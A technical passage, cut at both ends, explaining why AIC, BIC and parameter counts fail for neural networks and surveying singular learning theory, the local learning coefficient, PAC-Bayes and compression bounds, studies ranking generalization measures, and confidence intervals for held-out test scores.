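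Adding trees to a random forest moves the two measures that need no prediction error in opposite directions, lowering Curth and colleagues' count and raising Allerbo and Schön's feature-similarity complexity. Both calculations can be right, because averaging more trees makes each prediction less sensitive to the noise in any one outcome, which lowers the count, and also lets the forest represent a wider range of functions, which raises the complexity. In linear regression, the number of parameters, p, measures both properties and also determines how far to correct the training error. Feature-similarity complexity provides no such correction. Heavy regularization can make a regression on fixed features predict almost the same value everywhere without changing its complexity score, so a network's score can't be used to estimate its error on new data.

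## Why AIC, BIC and tests on coefficients assume too much

Statisticians often choose between models with a score that adds a penalty for complexity to the training loss. The best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Let L(w) be the average negative log-probability that a model with parameters w gives to the n training outcomes, ŵ the best-fitting parameters, and d their number. Then, with natural logarithms and lower scores being better,

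AIC = nL(ŵ) + d

BIC = nL(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

Textbooks usually print twice these values. AIC and BIC have different aims, as Drton and Plummer (2013) explain in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data. BIC approximates how probable the data are under the model as a whole, and in many settings it selects the smallest true model given enough data.

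The formulas for AIC and BIC hold only for large samples. On the alloy data, replacing the line with the sixth-degree polynomial lowers nL by 14.1, but the five extra coefficients add only 5 to AIC and 6.4 to BIC. Both scores therefore favour the polynomial, even though it swings between the data points.

With networks, AIC and BIC give absurd results for a different reason. Their penalty for the number of weights can be larger than any possible improvement in fit. The small Inception network from the random-label experiments has 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images. Giving each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth produces a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000. A perfect fit has a loss of 0, so no model can improve on this by more than 115,000. The network's penalty is 1.6 million under AIC and 8.9 million under BIC, so both scores rank uniform guessing above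 a network that classifies 86% of new photographs correctly.

### Where BIC's penalty comes from

BIC approximates the *free energy*, −log Z, where Z is the probability of the data averaged over a prior distribution φ(w) for the parameters:

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

The Laplace approximation gives this integral in four steps.

1. With a lot of data, parameters that fit noticeably worse than ŵ contribute almost nothing, so only the neighbourhood of ŵ matters.
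2. The loss is flat at its minimum, so nearby it is approximately quadratic: L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀJ(w − ŵ). The matrix J holds the second derivatives of the loss. In large samples and for a correct model, it approaches the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data determine the parameters.
3. The integral is now that of a Gaussian bell, so Z ≈ exp(−nL(ŵ)) φ(ŵ) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det J.
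4. Taking the negative logarithm gives nL(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, plus terms that do not grow with n.

The data narrow each parameter to a range about 1/√n wide, and each parameter adds ½ log n to the penalty.

Step 1 assumes that only one parameter value gives the best-fitting function. Step 3 divides by √det J, which requires an invertible Fisher information matrix. A model is *regular* if it meets both conditions everywhere and *singular* otherwise. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) classifies neural networks as singular, along with much older models such as mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models. AIC's penalty of d depends on the same quadratic approximation.

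### Different weights, same predictions

In a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, two units can swap all their incoming and outgoing weights without changing the function the network computes. The units can be arranged in 512! ways, a number with 1,167 digits, so the best weights are never unique. This alone would barely affect BIC, because separate copies of the same peak multiply the marginal likelihood Z by a constant and leave the (d/2) log n term unchanged.

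Rescaling the weights causes a bigger problem. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and its constant doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor can replace 2, with the outgoing weights divided by it, so the equivalent weights form a continuous curve. The loss does not change along that curve, so J has no curvature in that direction and its determinant is zero. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) points out that the Fisher information matrix of a ReLU network of this kind is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

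Units that do nothing can free far more parameters. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the predictions. In the 512-unit network for small photographs, this frees more than 2,000 weights per unit. The number of units the network can spare depends on how complicated the true relationship is, so the right penalty depends on the data source as well as the network.

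### Why a single weight has no useful p-value

In regression, the standard error of a coefficient comes from the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. A ReLU network's matrix has no inverse, because scaling up a unit's incoming weights and bias and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. Adding a small number to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but the standard errors then depend on the number chosen. Weight decay does pick out one scaling of each unit, though that scale comes from the penalty rather than the data.

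Even a valid standard error describes uncertainty about a true value, and a single network weight, such as the third incoming weight of unit 17, doesn't have one. Swapping unit 17 with another unit in its layer, along with their weights, moves that weight elsewhere without changing the network's output. And if unit 17 has no effect on the output, it makes no difference whether the weight is zero. One can still test claims about the predictions, such as whether a network trained without a certain input predicts worse.

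### The smallest example

The model y = a·b·x + noise is a linear network with one hidden unit. If the true slope is zero, every pair (a, b) with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, so the true parameters form a cross instead of a point. If the noise and x both have variance 1 and x has mean 0, the Fisher information matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for every a and b.

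BIC counts two parameters and adds log n. To find the correct penalty, let a and b be spread evenly between −1 and 1. With n observations, the data cannot tell a slope from zero if it is smaller than about δ = 1/√n. The share of pairs with |ab| < δ is

δ + δ log(1/δ) = (1 + ½ log n)/√n

and the negative logarithm of this share is ½ log n − log log n, up to a term that stays bounded. At n = 10,000, BIC's penalty is 9.2 and the correct one is about 2.4.

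The single-coefficient regression y = s·x has a penalty of ½ log n, or 4.6, so the model with two parameters is the *less* complex one here. This is because the true slope is zero, and a product of two evenly spread numbers lies close to zero more often than a single evenly spread number does. If the true slope were not zero, the log log n term would vanish and the two models would have the same penalty.

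Drton and Plummer found a similar effect by simulation in a mixture of two normal distributions with three unknown parameters. BIC implies that twice the log of the averaged likelihood, measured relative to the true likelihood, falls by 3 for each unit increase in log n. In the simulations, it fell by 2.98 when the data came from a genuine mixture and by 1.62 when they came from a single normal distribution. The theory for singular models predicts a fall of 1.5 in the second case.

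### The learning coefficient, WBIC and WAIC

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, extends the calculation to singular models in general. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient* and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The free energy is then

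nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded term, where w₀ is a parameter with the lowest expected loss. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back BIC. The a·b example has λ = ½ and m = 2, and the general formula for two-layer linear networks, which Liu and Suzuki (2024) tabulate in *Learning under Singularity*, gives the same values. A useful way to read λ is as the number of extra bits of precision the weights need when the permitted error is halved.

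Twice λ therefore takes the place of the number of parameters in BIC, though it need not be a whole number. Unlike effective degrees of freedom, λ depends on the unknown process that generated the data, which makes it awkward to use. In regression with a limited-rank coefficient matrix, for example, an analyst would need to know the true rank to calculate the penalty used to choose the rank.

Watanabe's *widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (WBIC) avoids this circularity. It is the average of nL(w) over a weakened posterior distribution, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/log n. The weakening lets the parameters vary enough to raise this average by about λ log n, so WBIC can be computed without knowing λ.

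The *widely applicable information criterion* (WAIC) has AIC's aim, estimating the loss on new data:

WAIC = T + V/n

Here T is the training loss of the prediction averaged over the ordinary posterior. V is the sum, over the training observations, of the variance of each observation's log-probability across that posterior. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, V is about d, as in AIC. WAIC and WBIC normally need separate rounds of sampling, but *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) derives a way to approximate WAIC from the samples drawn for WBIC.

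### BIC can still choose correctly

A wrong penalty can still lead BIC to the right model. Nguyen and Hirose (2026) prove this for factor analysis, a singular model that explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones, in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*. Under their conditions, BIC converges on the smallest number of factors that gives the best approximation to the data. Earlier work established similar results for mixtures. But consistency requires little of the penalty. In Nguyen and Hirose's theorem, the extra penalty for superfluous factors only has to grow faster than log log n and more slowly than n, which an overestimate of λ log n can easily do.

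The reply is correct, but it does not help much with deep networks. The theorem assumes a fixed list of candidates, unlimited data, and conditions on how the best candidates relate to each other. In smaller samples, BIC tends to choose too low a rank in limited-rank regression, as the values of λ suggest. Someone choosing an image classifier also usually wants accurate predictions and has little interest in finding the smallest correct network. These aims can conflict. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) shows that, in a simple family of normal mixtures, an AIC-like score achieves the best possible worst-case rate of error, while any score that reliably finds the right number of components falls short of that rate by a factor that grows without limit.

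### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network, and a trained network occupies only one small region of the possible weights anyway. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore define a local version, which measures how the volume of good weights shrinks around the trained weights w*. They estimate it as follows:

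1. Start at w* and take small gradient steps on random batches of training data, adding random noise each time. An extra term pulls the weights back towards w*.
2. Discard the early steps and record the loss at the later ones.
3. Subtract the loss at w* from the average recorded loss, and multiply the difference by n/log n.

The estimated learning coefficient is low if the weights can move a long way without raising the loss. In a regular model with d parameters, each parameter would add one half, so the coefficient would be d/2.

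Deep linear networks are singular, but their exact coefficients are known, so they can be used to check the estimates. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues then applied the method to ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries over part of the previous step) each lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy, while training loss reached zero in most runs. The coefficient therefore showed differences that training loss could not. However, the true values for ResNet18 are unknown, and the researchers recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks.

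*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimate with how far language models could be compressed before their loss rose by a set amount. It used Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at many points in training. Models with higher coefficients tended to be harder to compress, and when compression meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was a straight line over much of training. This is a valuable check because the two measurements work quite differently. However, a straight line only supports comparisons between models, because the estimates could all be off by the same factor and the relationship would still be straight.

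Exact learning coefficients are still known only for small or special models. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm for a broad class of models with two parameters. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower the coefficient.

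### Limits of the estimates and the theory

The sampling is not guaranteed to work. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, existing proofs that such samplers converge limit how fast the gradient of the loss can grow, and even linear networks with two or more layers exceed that limit. Of the five samplers they tested on linear networks with known coefficients, the most faithful was a variant that adapts the step size to each weight. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a study of abrupt changes during training, reports that the sampler's settings had to be tuned to make its estimates numerically stable, and lists the step size, the strength of the pull and the number of steps for each experiment.

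WBIC is similarly sensitive. Liu and Suzuki simulated data from two normal clusters and multiplied the exponent 1/log n by a constant. With a constant of 1, which is Watanabe's definition, WBIC found two clusters, and with 10 it found three. The extra cluster is unsurprising, since a constant of 10 cuts the penalty to about a tenth.

The theory describes how a fixed model behaves as the number of independent observations grows. It does not specify how many observations are enough, and many networks are overparameterized. Words in a text are also not independent, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe extending the theory to dependent data as an open problem.

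For judging a particular network, the gap between the posterior average and a single trained set of weights matters more. When the model contains the truth, a prediction averaged over the whole posterior has an expected error of about λ/n above the noise floor. For a single best-fitting set of weights, Murfet and colleagues give the error as C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in singular models. The weights that gradient descent finds need not be a draw from the posterior either. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material, which settles into a distorted version of the posterior that favours the regions training can reach. Two networks with the same local learning coefficient can therefore differ in their error on new data.

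## Predicting test error from the trained weights

The local learning coefficient is one of many *generalization measures*, numbers that researchers compute from a trained network and its training data to try to predict the network's error on new data. If one of them predicted this error well enough, researchers could train on all their labelled data instead of holding some back for testing. Such a measure might also explain why one network predicts better than another.

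Some of these numbers come with a guarantee. A *generalization bound* is a theorem which says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

error on new data ≤ training error + penalty

The guarantee holds only if the training examples and the new data are drawn independently from the same source. Even then, a penalty above 1 makes the bound uninformative, because an error rate never exceeds 1. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. Other measures come with no guarantee, so they are useful only if experiments show that networks with lower values have lower test error. Many of these measures are simplified versions of vacuous bounds.

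### Capacity, norms and margins

In the oldest bounds, the penalty depends on the whole class of models. It is of the order of √(VC dimension/n), where the VC dimension is the standard measure of a class's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. A ReLU network's VC dimension is at least of the order of its number of weights. With 1.6 million weights and n = 50,000 images, the ratio under the root is about 33.

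*Rademacher complexity* replaces the worst case with an average. With two classes, written as +1 and −1, it is

R = average over random labels s of the maximum over models h of (1/n) Σ sᵢh(xᵢ)

and the penalty is R plus a small term. A class that can fit any random labels has R = 1, so this bound is vacuous too.

Bounds based on the size of the weights can do better than the VC bound. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear classifier. The VC bound explains why the classifier predicts well when it has far fewer input features than training examples, but fails when it has far more. The weight-based penalty depends on the length of the weight vector rather than the number of features, so it is still small in that case if the classifier separates the classes by a wide gap. However, multiplying all the weights by ten changes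 the bound without changing any classification, so the length of the vector can't be what makes the classifier predict well.

The table lists common measures of this kind, mostly in the forms used by Zhang and Louis (2025) in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. Lower values are supposed to mean lower test error.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialization | √(Σ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖²/n) | How far training moved the weights Wᵢ of each layer from their starting values Wᵢ⁰ |
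| Product of spectral norms | √(Π sᵢ²/n) | How much the layers can amplify a change in the input, where sᵢ is the most that layer i can stretch it |
| Path norm | √(S/n) | The strength of all routes from input to output, where S multiplies the squared weights along each route and adds up the results |
| Inverse margin | 1/γ | How narrowly the correct class beats the runner-up, where γ is the 10th percentile of its lead on the training set |
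| Sharpness | 1/(σ√n) | How little noise the weights tolerate, where σ is the most noise that keeps training error below 10% |

### PAC-Bayes and compression

A penalty doesn't have to treat all networks alike. Suppose that an analyst gives every possible network h a probability P(h) before looking at the data. A short argument then yields the bound from which Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) start in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*:

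1. For one network fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²).
2. Choose t separately for each network so that this chance equals δP(h). The solution is t = √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/2n].
3. These chances add up to at most δ. With probability 1 − δ, no network exceeds its own t, so it doesn't matter how training picks one.

Compressing a network can therefore tighten the guarantee on its test error. If a network can be described in K bits, using a code chosen beforehand, we can assign it probability P(h) = 2^(−K), so log 1/P(h) is K log 2. With 50,000 images and 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network from the random-label experiments has a penalty of 19. The penalty falls below 1 only if the whole network fits into about 144,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

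*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the argument to networks with random weights. The analyst picks a prior distribution over weights before seeing the data and a posterior distribution after training. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn from the posterior, and its penalty is about √(D/2n), where n is the number of training examples and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. D is large when the posterior gives high probability to weights that the prior made improbable. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, D is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

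If n = 50,000, σ = 0.01 and training ends at a distance of 1 from the centre of the prior, D is 5,000 and the penalty is √(5,000/100,000), or 0.22. Even with no training errors, the bound only guarantees a test error rate of at most 22%. At a distance of 5.5, D is about 150,000 and the penalty is 1.22, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. A larger σ would shrink D, but it would also add noise to the weights and raise the training error, especially for a sharp minimum. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore combine distance and sharpness in a single number.

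In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds on test error for networks with many more weights than training examples by searching over Gaussian posteriors for the one with the best bound. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues produced much tighter bounds by compressing networks heavily, and argued that these were tight enough to explain generalization.

Zhang and Louis dispute this. When they gave the method more training data, the divergence hardly changed. The compressed network's training error was large and rose until it was close to the test error. The bound was tight mostly because the compressed network did about as badly on its training data as on new data. The bound is still valid for the compressed network, but it doesn't explain much about the original, which fits its training data almost perfectly.

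### Why tight bounds are hard to find

VC, Rademacher and many norm-based bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning that they hold for every model in a class at once. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that no refinement of this approach may be enough to explain why deep networks predict well on new data. They found that some published bounds grew with the size of the training set while the actual error shrank. They also trained networks to tell apart points on two nested spheres in many dimensions, and the networks did well on new points. Then they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The altered set is statistically like any other sample, but the network gets nearly all of it wrong. A uniform bound has to allow for such samples, so its penalty stays close to 1 however well the network predicts.

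*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in overparameterized settings, no bound on test error computed only from the training set and the trained model can be tight for every source of data. The same training set and interpolating network could have come from a source on which the network predicts well or from one on which it predicts badly. The bound has the same value in both cases, so if it is high enough for the bad source, it is loose for the good one. A bound can still be tight on the sources that matter in practice, but the training set alone can't show that the data come from one of them.

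### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. It counted whole documents as the independent examples. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this approach requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruins its performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) instead counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. Because there are far more tokens than documents, milder compression was enough to give non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The guarantee is narrower, since it covers only fresh next tokens after the contexts in the training text.

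Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound for models with about one parameter per 20 training tokens, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. With 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they estimated a penalty of about 1.8, which added to a training cross-entropy of about 2 gives a bound of about 3.8. A loss of 2 is like guessing evenly among 7 tokens, 3.8 is like guessing among 45, and 10.8 is like guessing among the whole vocabulary. The bound is informative but loose, especially since the measured gap between training and test loss is usually tiny when a model sees most of its data only once. The bound improved with model size on the Pythia models.

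Bounds can be much closer for *fine-tuning*, where an existing model is trained further. The base model is fixed beforehand, so the bound's penalty covers only the change to the weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on problems whose answers a program can check. They trained a fairly large add-on to the weights, trained a tiny one to imitate it, and then rounded each number in the tiny one to one of five values. The model with the tiny add-on kept 84–97% of the accuracy it had with the larger one. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and above that of the base model. This took between 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems per field. The guarantee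 no longer holds if users ask kinds of questions that differ from the training problems, and nobody has shown that such small add-ons are enough for the largest models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) extends the approach to models that assess the safety of another model's output.

### Ranking networks by a measure

A vacuous bound may still rank networks correctly by test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, using more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks. In the main experiment they varied seven settings, including depth, width, step size and batch size, with three values each, for a total of 2,187 combinations. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 until its training loss was about 0.01, so that training loss could not be used to rank the networks.

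Their first score, τ, is the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly by generalization gap, minus the share it ranks wrongly. A measure can do well on τ by tracking one influential setting. For example, a measure that captured only depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362. Their second score, Ψ, therefore compares networks that differ in only one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

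| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random error (standard deviation 2 points) | 0.714 | 0.487 |

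Several measures with respectable theory behind them tended to rank networks in the wrong order. For instance, networks with larger spectral norms tended to generalize better. Sharpness did best, with a τ of 0.484, which means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. When two networks differed by a single change, it did about as well as knowing the true gap to within a couple of percentage points.

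Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a theory of generalization that works on average can still fail completely for some kinds of change, and a user wouldn't know which. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. The networks in each pair differed in one setting, and they discarded pairs whose difference in error was within the noise. Every measure had at least one change of setting for which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

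Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based ones did best on changes of step size. The effects of depth and width were hard to predict with any of them. Width hardly affected the error of these networks, and only 328 of the 4,000 planned comparisons of width showed a difference larger than the noise. Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, since one bad combination among hundreds is enough to fail it. But that is the right standard for a proposed explanation, and for a measure that someone would have to rely on without a test set to check it.

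### The fragility audit

Zhang and Louis tested whether a measure stays constant when test error does. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They varied the step size and the optimizer, using either gradient descent with momentum or Adam, which adapts the step size to each weight.

With momentum and a step size of 0.01, the path norm was around 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as they grew. With Adam at the same step size, it was around 0.1 and went both down and up. With Adam's step size reduced to 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three versions. This failure to track test error is serious because the path norm was a strong candidate. Unlike simpler norms, it doesn't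 change when someone rescales a ReLU unit without altering the network's output.

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training label, rising with Adam at a step size of 0.01 and falling with momentum. As the researchers gave a growing share of the images wrong labels, the path norm rose with one Adam step size and fell with another that differed by a factor of ten.

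A leading PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but had a different fault. Its formula is

√[(‖w‖²/4σ² + log(n/δ) + 10)/n]

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and σ is the tolerated noise. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on handwritten digits (MNIST), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Error is lowest on the digits and highest on CIFAR-10, and it falls at different rates as training data are added. The measure had nearly the same values on all three, so it could not tell an easy data set from a hard one.

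To compare more measures, they trained three architectures on two data sets with many combinations of settings. They paired runs whose test errors were within one percentage point and calculated the typical factor by which a measure differed within a pair. The factor was 1.2 for the inverse margin, 1.7 for the PAC-Bayes measure above, 2.9 for the path norm and about 10²⁸ for the product of spectral norms. It was 1.09 for a PAC-Bayes variant that scales the noise to each weight. The number of weights had a factor of exactly 1 because it doesn't depend on training, but it predicts test error very poorly. Stability is therefore necessary for a useful measure but not sufficient.

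Optimizers affect how well networks generalize, and Zhang and Louis argue that a good measure should respond to a change of optimizer when the predictions change and not otherwise. Their clearest evidence comes from networks with normalization layers, where multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the predictions. They proved that training with an exponentially growing step size, and weight decay adjusted to match, can give exactly the same predictions at every step as ordinary training while the weights grow ever larger. In experiments, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures then rose by many orders of magnitude while test error stayed flat. The ResNet-50 comparisons are weaker evidence on this point, because two networks with equal test error can still make different mistakes.

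### Bounds on functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis suspect that these measures fail because they describe one particular set of weights, when only the function that the network computes matters for prediction. They compare them with a PAC-Bayes bound that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights labels every training example correctly. For two classes,

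error < 1 − exp[−(log 1/P + small terms)/(n − 1)]

If a random network gets all 10,000 training labels right with probability e^(−1,000), the bound on test error is about 10%. The bound is correctly uninformative for random labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples, and their probabilities add up to 1, so a typical labelling has a probability of at most about 2^(−n). The bound is then at least 50%.

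On two-class versions of the three data sets, this bound was close to the test error and ranked the data sets in the right order. It also rose smoothly as more labels were wrong. Another test scrambled the pixels of the handwritten digits. Scrambling every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from the whole previous layer, so the error stayed near 3% and the bound at 14.2%. Scrambling that destroyed the pattern raised the error to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%.

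The bound is stable partly because its value is the same for every optimizer, step size and stopping time, which also means it can't help anyone choose between them. It applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to the one somebody trained. P is far too small to measure directly, so researchers estimate it by treating the network as infinitely wide, which makes the network a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model. That approximation leaves out *feature learning*, the way a network adapts its internal representations to the data, which is often important. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and use the bound as a benchmark for other measures. Researchers still lack good approximations for large modern networks.

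### Practical uses

For now these measures are mainly research tools. Researchers can compare them with the test error of trained networks to check whether a theory of generalization correctly predicts how error changes with depth, data and noise. A practitioner with little validation data could also use a measure such as sharpness to help choose between similar networks, but only after checking that it correctly ranks comparable networks that differ in the same way. A low value for a single network is not by itself evidence of a low error rate.

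Non-vacuous bounds are more useful, since they give a real guarantee without using up any labelled data. That could help when someone fine-tunes a model on a large set of examples and can accept a heavily compressed result. Usually, though, it's easier to set some data aside. Zhu and colleagues point out that the compression penalty disappears on labelled data that played no part in choosing the model. With 10,000 such examples, the remaining penalty at 95% confidence is √(log 20/20,000), or 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the size of the network. For the compression bound to have an equally small penalty with 50,000 training examples, the network would have to fit into 17 bits.

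## What error on held-out data estimates, and how precisely

Testing a network on held-out data requires no analysis of its weights, unlike the bounds and measures above. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) date the use of shared data sets as benchmarks to the 1980s.

### The argument for held-out testing

The case for trusting a test score rests on three premises:

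1. The test examples are independent draws from the distribution that the model will face in use.
2. They played no part in building the model, including the choice of its settings and of when to stop training.
3. The score measures what matters to the user.

If all three hold, the model's average error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of its average error in use. The model is fixed before the test, so its error on a randomly drawn example is a random number whose expected value is, by definition, the model's average error in use. The average of n such errors has the same expected value.

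This reasoning does not depend on the number of weights, the shape of the noise or how training found the weights. Held-out testing therefore works for interpolating and singular models, where training R², F-tests and BIC fail. The test examples also have new inputs, so the score estimates random-X error.

Test error can be misleading if the test set is contaminated or used repeatedly, or if the model is used under different conditions. The choice of error measure is also a matter of judgement. Accuracy, for example, counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, but a hospital might consider the missed tumour worse. Test error also measures only the strength of fit, so an error of 14% may come from noisy labels or from a pattern that the network missed.

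### R² on held-out data

Held-out R² applies the usual formula to examples kept out of the fit:

held-out R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Both sums run over the held-out examples, and ȳ is their mean. The result is negative when the model predicts those examples less accurately than their mean would. Take the earlier regression with 100 observations, and suppose that the inputs account for half the variance of the outcome, so that the best possible R² is 0.5. The expected errors then give roughly these values:

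| Coefficients | R² on training data | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| 90 | 0.95 | −4.5 |

Statistical packages report held-out R² for neural networks too. According to JMP's *Training and Validation Measures of Fit* (2025), the software lists R² separately for the training and validation sets. For categorical outcomes, it adds an "entropy R²", which compares the network's log-likelihood with that of a model that always gives the same probabilities. A value of 0 means the network does no better than the constant model.

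Held-out R² measures strength of fit without being inflated by overfitting to the training data. But like ordinary R², it rises with the spread of the inputs, so values from different data sets are hard to compare.

### Margins of error

If a model gets a proportion p of n independent test examples right, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 900 out of 1,000, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, so the interval is 90% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. At the same accuracy, a margin of half a percentage point takes 1.96² × 0.09/0.005², or about 14,000 examples.

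The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 photographs, so the small Inception network's accuracy of 85.75% has a margin of error of 0.7 points. Its lead of almost ten points over AlexNet therefore can't be due to a lucky choice of test photographs. At 90% accuracy, the margin would be 0.6 points. The margin of 1.2 points quoted earlier for 10,000 examples is larger because it comes from an inequality that holds for any sample size and error rate.

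The formula fails when the observed error rate is near 0% or 100%. If a network makes no mistakes on 100 examples, the calculated margin is zero, but a network with a true error rate of 3% would also make no mistakes about one time in twenty. Between these extremes, the formula works well. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the variation observed when the data were redrawn in three classification tasks, and found reasonable agreement. For a loss such as cross-entropy, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n.

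### Comparing two models on the same examples

Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 test examples right and model B gets 920. Their separate intervals are 90.0 ± 1.9 and 92.0 ± 1.7, which overlap. Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 2.0 ± 2.5 points, so B's lead could be chance. But both models answered the same examples, and a count of agreements and disagreements contains more information:

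| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 885 | 15 |
| **A wrong** | 35 | 65 |

The models agree on 950 examples, so the difference in their accuracy comes entirely from the other 50. B alone is right on 35 of those. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time. Scoring each example as +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise gives a *paired* interval of 2.0 ± 1.4 points, which excludes zero.

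The variance of a difference A − B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). Models tend to make errors on the same examples, so the covariance is usually positive and pairing narrows the interval without more test data. Pairing requires each model's result on each example, which published tables of scores rarely include.

### Evaluations of language models

Language model scores often come without error bars. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for computing them, points out that the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Runs differ because language models usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so a model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

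Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool and splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = [Var(x) + E(σ²)/K]/n

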